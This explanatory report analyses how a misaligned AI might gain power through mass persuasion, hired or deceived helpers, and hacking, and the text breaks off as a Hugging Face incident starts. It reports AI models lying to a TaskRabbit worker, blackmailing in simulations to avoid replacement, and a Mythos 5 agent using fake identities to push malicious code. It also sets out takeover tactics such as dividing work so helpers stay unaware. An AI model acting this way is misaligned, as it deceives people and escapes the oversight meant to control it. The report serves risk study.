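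Hitler's speeches are an obvious test of the power of words alone. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, compared support for the Nazis in places where he did and didn't speak, across five national elections. They found that the speeches made a negligible difference except in the 1932 presidential runoff, which followed an unusually short, intense and one-sided campaign and which Hitler lost. Their comparison could miss the effect of newspapers, which carried his words to places he never visited. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 because a few politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him, though they probably wouldn't have done so if he had led a small party.

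The AI in Ord's illustrative scenario also uses more than eloquence. The scenario starts much like Karnofsky's, with the AI hiding copies of itself on hacked computers. The AI then steals money through those computers and gets human help through blackmail, propaganda or payment.

### Reaching people and gaining their trust

An AI that relied on persuasion alone to get help could lose people at every step. It would have to reach a person, earn enough trust to be heard, change a belief, turn that belief into an action, and make the effect last as long as the plan required.

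Most experiments don't measure how hard it is to reach people, because the researchers pay them to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of reaching and persuading voters in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two survey experiments with about 10,000 people, chatbots were roughly as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of getting voters' attention, the team estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Persuading a million voters would then cost about $50–75 million, which an AI that had traded successfully on financial markets might be able to afford.

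But Chen and colleagues also concluded that campaigns could expand their usual methods much more easily than chatbot persuasion. A chatbot needs people to write back, while an advertisement can interrupt them when they are doing something else. The models in the study are now old, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which also compares AI with campaign advertisements, calls AI "a powerful alternative for persuasion". However, even a better model can persuade people only if they engage with it.

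A hidden site running 100,000 copies of the AI could hold about ten million 14-minute conversations a day, if each copy handled one at a time. Finding ten million people a day who wanted to discuss public policy with a stranger for that long would be much harder.

A misaligned AI that already ran as a popular assistant would have a large audience, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. But its developer could read those conversations and might notice the same odd advice in thousands of them. An escaped copy could talk to people without the developer seeing, but it would first have to find people to talk to.

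An AI may gain people's trust more easily than one would expect. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Users of one, Replika, soon felt comfortable sharing intimate details of their lives. Sessions with another, Xiaoice, averaged 23 conversational turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people, according to an in-house study. A chatbot with that kind of relationship could wait months before asking the user for anything.

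Telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to protect them. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, some chatbots claimed to be human and others said they were AI, and both had the same effect. A warning about motives seems to work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice explaining that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that people can prompt them to manipulate. A more specific version told participants which way the AI would push them. If an AI's aims were secret, nobody could write the specific version, but people could still use the general one.

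### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

The strongest evidence that AI can change beliefs comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

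In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 contestants. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to spend about eight hours researching the proposals. The professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. The best performer in each group, except the members of the public, won £1,000.

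| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion relative to the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

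The AI moved opinion by about 13 points on average. These figures are average movements along the scale, not percentages of people converted. The lead in the last row comes from a comparison within one experiment, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

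After coaching, the debaters improved by about one point, a gain small enough to be chance. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Producing more text faster is quite different from finding the one sentence nobody can resist, as superintelligences do in fiction. An advantage based on volume may shrink in speech, because listeners can't take in 300 words at a glance.

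Information also worked best in an earlier, much larger study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive 19 models were with 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a percentage point on average. The study estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points.

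Extra training aimed at persuasion could have a larger effect. The team trained one model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose among at least a dozen drafts by another model. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o, which was then among OpenAI's leading models. An AI could therefore persuade well without a large data centre, though it would need many conversations to learn from.

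Changes that made AI models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. But when they told a later version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

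In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants thought the persuader had lied. A dishonest AI would therefore face little penalty in a single conversation. If the conversations continued for months, the other person would have more chances to check its claims.

### From agreement to action

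The fourth experiment in the 2026 series used real money. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

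Researchers have also tested whether AI can persuade people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about eight real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, people had to give a real name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

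The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The information strategy was among the best at changing opinions but increased signing the least (by 16.2 points), while a mixture of all the strategies increased it the most (by 23.7 points). Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

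An AI looking for helpers would therefore do better to find people who already wanted something close to its plan than to convert its opponents. This wouldn't limit it much if it could misdescribe the plan, since many people would support a particular candidate or cheaper electricity for data centres without knowing that an AI wanted the same thing.

These actions required little of participants, however. The bonus was money they had only just received, and signing a petition takes a minute. One task in the petition study took more effort: participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. The AI increased the average by 2.3 clicks, but the increase was no longer statistically significant when the team left out a petition on child poverty. A takeover would require some people to hand over access, break the law or disobey orders, which researchers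 could hardly test on volunteers. Nobody knows whether an AI that can persuade people to give up 21 pence could also persuade them to do these things.

### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people they had studied. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1, and the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

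The effects lasted better in shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, and Chen and colleagues found that more than half remained after five weeks. That could be long enough for a plan that needed the public to do something on one particular day, but a plan that needed support for years would require talking to people repeatedly. It isn't known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people tire of them.

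Participants also heard only one side in each conversation. In an election or a debate about regulating AI, opponents would answer back, and they could use AI too. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) gives a hint of what happens when everybody has the same tool. It compared petitions written before and after the site offered AI writing help. Readers rated the later ones higher for writing quality (an average of 3.43 against 2.73) and found them more persuasive, but outcomes did not change. Perhaps the better petitions were competing with one another for the same readers. The study concerned written petitions, so a chatbot that argues with each reader might do better.

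On this evidence, mass persuasion could tip a close vote or delay a law, but it is a poor way to recruit an army. It would also be hard to do in secret, since millions of people would see the messages.

### One well-placed person

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, argues that an AI only slightly more persuasive than the best humans could take power through a few human proxies. The AI could back several ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. The head of an AI company would be an especially valuable target, because that person controls software that other businesses run and a chatbot used by much of the world.

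The post followed an argument with a friend who held that power is mostly an efficient market. The friend argued that if there were an easy way to take over a country, somebody would already have used it, and that societies push back against new tricks in a way that computers don't. The post's reply is that Lenin and Hitler did take over countries, and that both had written down their plans years earlier, so it can't have been pure luck. This is a fair point, but it has the same problem as Ord's examples, because many other people wrote down plans to take over a country and failed.

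Experiments provide hardly any evidence on how easily AI could persuade political leaders. An average across thousands of paid volunteers is a poor guide to how one minister with advisers, rivals and a great deal to lose would respond. Leaders might be harder to persuade because other people check their decisions, or easier because they already ask AI systems for advice and have little time to examine the answers. The UK AI Security Institute has run a test in which an agent pressured a software maintainer, but a maintainer only has authority over a piece of code.

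Burtell and Woodside recount the best-known real case. In 2022, Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. After long conversations with the model, Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had never intended. He was an insider with technical knowledge, and he risked his job for the belief. But his supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave, and LaMDA gained nothing. To gain something this way, an AI would need to persuade someone nobody else could overrule, or several people who would normally check each other.

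Backing many proxies makes success more likely, but each additional person approached increases the chance of discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 5% chance of reporting a suspicious approach. The chance that nobody has reported one is then about 60% after ten approaches and about 8% after fifty.

### Persuasion while robots are clumsy

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, an AI has to rely on people for anything physical, including its own electricity and hardware. Persuasion would matter so much during this period because it would give the AI influence over those people without requiring robots.

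They expect this to work best where power is concentrated. In a government or company with a strict hierarchy, an AI would only have to influence the people at the top, who would pass its wishes down as orders. Their example is a dictator who does what the AI wants in return for technological or political advantages. (This is closer to a bargain than to persuasion, and it doesn't require the dictator to believe anything false.)

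Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attempt at persuasion could reveal part of an AI's plan. The AI might reduce this risk by building trust first, or by nudging someone who was already choosing between two options. Such a nudge would be very hard to detect, because the person might have made the same choice anyway. An AI that expected its developer to shut it down or replace it might also accept a higher risk of discovery.

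The argument assumes superhuman persuasion, which is supported mostly by analogy. One analogy is an intelligent adult talking a child into something against the child's interests. But adults don't rely on argument alone, because they also control the child's food, home and sources of information. Another is Go, in which AI systems found strategies that the best human players had never imagined. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and get each result immediately. A system learning to persuade dictators couldn't practise on millions of them, and it might take years to find out whether an attempt had worked. A reader who replied to the forum post suspected that superhuman mathematics would come well before superhuman persuasion, because evolution has shaped people to persuade each other but not to prove theorems. The debaters' defeat is some evidence against this, at least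 for written arguments.

Another reader asked what an AI would do with its new power if civilisation still couldn't run without people. Someone answered that it would convince everybody that AI was safe, speed up the spread of robots that could do the work, and only then take over. Bengio and colleagues include advances in robotics, more data centres and less regulation among the things an AI might steer politics towards. This would take much less persuasion than Ord's examples. Companies and governments already have their own reasons to build robots and data centres, so the AI would only have to stop them from changing their minds.

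## People who act for pay, by deception or under threat

An AI that needs someone to move a parcel or open a door doesn't have to change that person's opinions. A courier delivers a box without having to agree with the sender, and most jobs are similar. Hiring or tricking someone may therefore be much easier than the political persuasion that researchers have measured.

An AI without a body would need three things to get physical work done this way. First, it would need money, which it could earn through online work, make on financial markets or steal. Second, it would need a way to reach people, such as email, a messaging app or a website for odd jobs. Third, it would need to divide the work into tasks that look harmless on their own, so that the people doing them would have little reason to ask what they were for. For example, one person might rent a storage unit, another might sign for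 a delivery, and a third might drive a van between two addresses.

Dividing a plan up like this works only for some steps. No cover story can make burning down a warehouse seem innocent, and an employee who hands over a password usually knows that it is against the rules. People who don't know the plan are also worse at carrying it out. A driver who doesn't know the purpose of a delivery can't tell that it has gone to the wrong place, or work out what to do when the gate is locked. The AI has to foresee such problems or stay in constant contact with its helpers, perhaps by directing them through earpieces.

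### Four reasons to help

A *recruited person* is someone who knowingly or unknowingly acts for an AI because of payment, deception, threats or sympathy. These four motives have different drawbacks.

| Kind of person | Why they help | Reliability | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | They want the money | Good for simple, legal jobs; worse as the risk rises | They may not know the purpose, but payments leave records |
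| Deceived | They believe a false story about who is asking, or why | Good until the story breaks down | They can reveal little, but have no reason to keep quiet once they discover the lie |
| Threatened | They fear exposure or harm | They do the minimum and look for a way out | Poor, because telling the police may end the threat |
| Willing | They sympathise with the AI or its aims | They work hard but may follow their own ideas | They keep secrets on purpose, but the AI has to reveal something to find them |

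Someone can belong to several of these groups, or move from one to another. A person who took money for a delivery and then learned it was part of a crime might keep working out of fear. A worker who doesn't know the employer is an AI may still understand the task, and might not care who ordered it.

Only willing helpers could safely know a large part of the plan, so they would matter most for skilled work that takes months. Threats look like the worst way to recruit people, since they give a stranger a strong motive to report the plan. The evidence that AI systems would make threats comes mainly from simulations. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to replace them, but the researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options.

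### Paying strangers

The best-known case of an AI hiring someone took place in 2023, when a research group tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the usual telling, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It then lied and said it was not a robot.

*The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals (now METR), which ran the test, shows how much the researchers helped the model. They told it to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. One of them carried out its browsing commands by hand. The worker opened the account within minutes. When the model then reached another CAPTCHA and planned to hand it to a copy of itself, a researcher replaced this reasoning with a hint that the worker could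 solve such puzzles.

The model came up with the lie itself, however. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, so it claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker sent the answers, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model went back to enter them, and the researcher ended the test. The job cost less than $30 before the tip.

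So a model from 2023 could invent a lie that satisfied a worker. The test is weak evidence of whether it could have hired anyone on its own, because the researchers supplied an account in good standing, an identity and a bank card, which would have been the hardest things for an AI to get.

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through RentAHuman, a website built for that purpose. Agents can search for workers, post jobs and pay for them, and the site holds the money until the work is done. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, reported in March that more than 590,000 people had registered. That is about 15 times the number of humanoid robots that makers shipped in the year to September 2026. RentAHuman has since claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*.

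Profiles are free to create, and there are far fewer jobs than profiles. A co-founder told Becher that people had completed about 5,500 jobs. Becher also reports 11,300 open jobs, which probably overstates the demand. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found only 303. Those listings had places for 12,049 workers, exactly the number that the site's home page displayed as its total of jobs. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled.

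It isn't even clear that many of the employers are AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings had arrived through channels meant for software, but a person could have been behind any of them. Three months later, YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings, of which requesters had already cancelled 531. All but one came from RentAHuman, and two rival sites were nearly empty. After the study removed advertisements and other entries that offered no task, 779 listings remained. The sites labelled 676 of these as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots, and those 72 appeared under only 20 displayed names.

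In October, RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, confirmed to Pérez Colomé (2026, *Hire a human*) that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents". In one such job, a Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in Budapest for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired them. The company also describes more ambitious uses in its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, including an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

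The site provides better evidence about workers than about AI employers. People there apply for almost any job. The 303 listings in February had attracted 50,953 applications, and a *Wired* journalist who cut his rate to $5 an hour still couldn't get hired. The median price was $25 per worker, so $1 million would pay for 40,000 jobs at that price. In Porto, according to Pérez Colomé, someone earned €9 for filming themselves walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes, with no explanation of why anyone wanted the video. An AI that needed someone to photograph a building or collect a parcel would have no trouble finding applicants.

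Workers also have little chance of finding out whom they are working for. The site's data listed 300 of the 303 employers as human, including every one that had posted through a software channel. Some jobs were obviously dishonest. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 listings for possible abuse, such as fraudulent accounts or impersonation, with one false alarm. Human criminals have bought this sort of help for years, though. Earlier research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved some kind of abuse.

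### False identities and sympathy

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get help from a real person without paying for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks, and ran the exercise 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

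In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July because of unusual network traffic and stopped the tests within an hour.

An outsider helped the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and publicly warned about it. The agent edited the code to look harmless and argued with him. A second account, also created by the agent, then posed as a satisfied user who had independently checked the change. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and said the two accounts made him begin to doubt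 his conclusion. He confirmed it by running the code in an isolated environment, with another AI model helping him assess it.

The agent lied persistently, using two accounts, and almost talked a well-informed maintainer out of a correct judgement. But it wanted to infect the project because it mistakenly believed this would give it control of a computer in the exercise. If the maintainer had agreed, the agent would have done real damage without getting any closer to its goal.

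The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs the instructions wrongly implied that the task was impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in other runs. AISI (2026) has since confirmed that the episode caused no real-world harm.

It is harder to establish whether the agent knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when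 Anthropic restarted the original episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, against 0–13% for three other models.

A lawsuit against Google describes a man whose alleged motive was closer to sympathy for a chatbot. No account published so far reports that a court has established the lawsuit's claims. Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini directed his son Jonathan, aged 36, to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport and to destroy records and witnesses. According to the summary of the complaint in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026), Jonathan had come to regard Gemini as his wife and believed that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse. In September 2025 he allegedly went to the area with knives and tactical gear to look for a humanoid robot and intercept a truck.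 No truck appeared, and he killed himself a few days later.

According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, the complaint also says that Gemini convinced him he had been chosen to lead a war to "free" it. Google replied that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, and that the company designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm.

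If the allegations are true, a chatbot led a man to prepare for violence without paying or threatening him. But the allegations don't show an AI using a person to get something it needed. The mission was part of a delusion, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that success would have given Gemini any new ability. A person in such distress would also be very hard to direct towards a precise task.

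### What human handlers have managed from a distance

The AI cases are few and most failed, so human precedents are a better guide to scale. European governments have accused Russian intelligence services of using messaging apps to recruit saboteurs, often untrained young people who work for modest sums. Russia denies the accusation.

In March 2024, men in London set fire to a warehouse that held goods bound for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, took instructions over Telegram, a messaging app, from people linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. His handler, who complained that Earl had acted without approval, was reluctant to pay him. Police arrested Earl within weeks, and a court later sentenced him to 17 years in prison. In Vilnius, prosecutors say, handlers promised two teenagers €10,000 to burn an IKEA shop. The shop caught fire, and police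 arrested both teenagers. In December 2023, a Polish court convicted 14 members of another network, who had placed cameras along railway lines used for aid to Ukraine. They were also preparing to derail trains but never did.

A success rate can't be calculated from court cases, because they leave out recruits who were never caught and those who took the money and did nothing. But the cases show that a distant handler can get strangers to commit serious crimes for a few thousand euros. The crimes were frightening and expensive, but aid kept reaching Ukraine.

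North Korea's remote IT workers have lasted longer. They use false or stolen identities to get programming jobs at foreign companies and send most of their pay home. In 2024 a United Nations panel reported estimates that several thousand of these workers bring in $250–600 million a year. They resemble a misaligned AI more than the saboteurs do, since their employers see them only on a screen.

They too needed local people, because employers post a laptop to an address in the United States and somebody there has to receive it and keep it running. Christina Chapman did this at her home in Arizona for about three years. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme reached more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million before investigators searched her house. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. In June 2025 the department announced searches of 29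 sites in 16 states suspected of hosting laptops in this way.

The IT workers probably lasted because they mostly delivered the working software that employers had paid for. KnowBe4, a security-training company, hired one in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. Its security team noticed him on the day his laptop began loading malware, and cut the laptop off within about half an hour. An AI that behaved like a good employee could likewise earn money and gain access for a long time, then be discovered quickly when it stopped behaving that way.

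Police could arrest Earl and Chapman but couldn't reach handlers in Russia or managers in North Korea, so the organisers could treat their helpers as disposable. An AI might lack this advantage. It can't go to prison, but if investigators trace its messages to the servers it runs on, they can shut it down, unless it already has copies somewhere they can't find or reach.

### Mistakes, informers and records

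A plan that depends on strangers faces a conflict between reliability and secrecy. Suppose that it has ten separate steps and that each hired person has an 80% chance of doing the job properly. All ten steps will then succeed only about 11% of the time. The AI could hire two people for every step, which raises the figure to 66%, or three, which raises it to 92%. But every additional person might inform, as with the ambitious proxies an AI might try to persuade. If each again has a 5% chance of doing so, and any report ends the plan, the overall odds look like this:

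| People per step | All ten steps done | Nobody reports it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 60% | 6% |
| 2 | 66% | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 92% | 21% | 20% |

The percentages are invented, and they assume that people fail and inform independently of each other. Even so, hiring more people soon stops helping. An AI could improve its odds by choosing jobs that seem too dull to report. The police may also ignore someone who complains of a strange but legal errand, so a report wouldn't always end the plan. For openly criminal work, the percentages probably overstate the AI's chances, since more people would refuse, panic or inform.

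Payment records may not prevent the first few jobs an AI pays for, but they let investigators connect people who have never met. RentAHuman pays through cryptocurrency, the card-payment company Stripe or credits on the site, according to Becher. Stripe and the site keep records, and the main cryptocurrencies keep a permanent public list of transactions. An AI that paid 40,000 people from a handful of accounts would leave a pattern that a bank or tax office could find, perhaps with the help of other AIs.

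Workers currently face stricter identity checks than whoever hires them. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of listings asked workers to prove who they were, while employers' labels came from the employers or the site and outsiders couldn't verify them. The Mythos 5 agent opened email and software accounts without human help, so the checks on such accounts no longer stop a capable model. Bank accounts and leases are harder to get because someone usually has to show a document and may have to appear in person. But Chapman's case shows that an operator who can't pass such a check needs only one person willing to lend a name and an address.

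## Cyber operations

An AI that depends on hired or deceived people has to plan for refusals, mistakes and informers. It can avoid some of these problems by breaking into computers, because anyone who finds the right flaw can use a machine without the owner's consent.

An AI could get money by hacking. The FBI blames North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than twice the highest estimate of what North Korea's remote IT workers earn in a year. An AI could also run more copies of itself on hacked servers, but most of the chips suited to large models sit in data centres whose owners rent them out by the hour and would probably notice missing capacity.

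An intruder can also take information. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) describes how the Chinese military copied the personal details of 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax over four months in 2017. Some stolen information gives the thief leverage over people. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people, many of whom had described their debts and past drug use when they applied for security clearance. An AI with records like those could work out whom to bribe, deceive or threaten.

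Finally, an intruder can disable equipment that computers control, including equipment people would need if they wanted to resist.

### Cheap attempts and shared discoveries

Schneier argues that computers change the speed, scale and scope of hacking. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly judges, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI is unlikely to change what human attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient, and to let them attack more targets.

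A misaligned AI would gain even more, because the work is entirely digital and a copy that finds a flaw can share it with all the others within seconds. Attempts are also cheap. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168 in a test that the UK's AISI published in December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts.

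Suppose an attempt on a better-protected target has only a 1% chance of success. If attempts were independent, 300 of them would give a 95% chance of at least one success, for about $50,000. The real chance is lower, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. But a failed attempt reveals much less than a failed bribe does. Criminals constantly probe company networks, so one more probe doesn't suggest that an AI is planning anything.

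### Stuxnet's thousand centrifuges

The Stuxnet malware, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best evidence that code can break machinery. Iran's Natanz plant had nearly 9,000 centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, when Stuxnet was active there in late 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank that follows Iran's nuclear programme, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them around that time. The institute couldn't tell how many of those Stuxnet had broken, because centrifuges of that type often failed anyway.

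The delay was limited. American officials privately put it at 18 months to two years, but outside experts doubted it was that long because Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during 2010.

The attackers also needed many things that a lone AI would struggle to get. They knew exactly which equipment Natanz used, and they reportedly practised on real centrifuges. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so somebody had to bring the code inside. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that a person recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped with this. Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers worldwide but did no known physical damage outside Natanz, because the attackers had written it for that plant. An AI trying to break many kinds of machinery would have to repeat much of this work for each.

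### What the tests measure

Researchers test hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step takeover of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the takeover would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment.

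The institute then built Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts. The testing company Irregular uses real, current software and hardware in its FrontierCyber suite, with challenges ranging from Easy to Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that no model solved an Elite challenge.

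| Test | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts (22 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 226 challenges |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra | 86 of 226 challenges |
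| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs |

AISI measures the pace of change by *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows about threefold in a year at the first rate and about sixfold at the second.

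Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would take a little over two years to get from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the suite's longest task. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more every time, only about half a year after Sonnet 4.5's release, though Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line. Because the suite has no other tasks that long, it can no longer measure how far the best models have got.

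On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests Astra got through the defences of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

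Irregular's outside test is a little less alarming. Irregular concluded that Astra could endanger real systems, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true, because "hardened" can describe anything from a carefully configured browser to a military network.

Zero Energy shows how quickly a cybersecurity test can become too easy. It took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on first use in just over five hours, though its median run took 15.4 hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models did original security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A setup error also helped the models by letting them reach internal systems directly, though without login details. The network was small, with no real users, and the goal was a single administrator's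 credential. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents attacking a real company started in one of these tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

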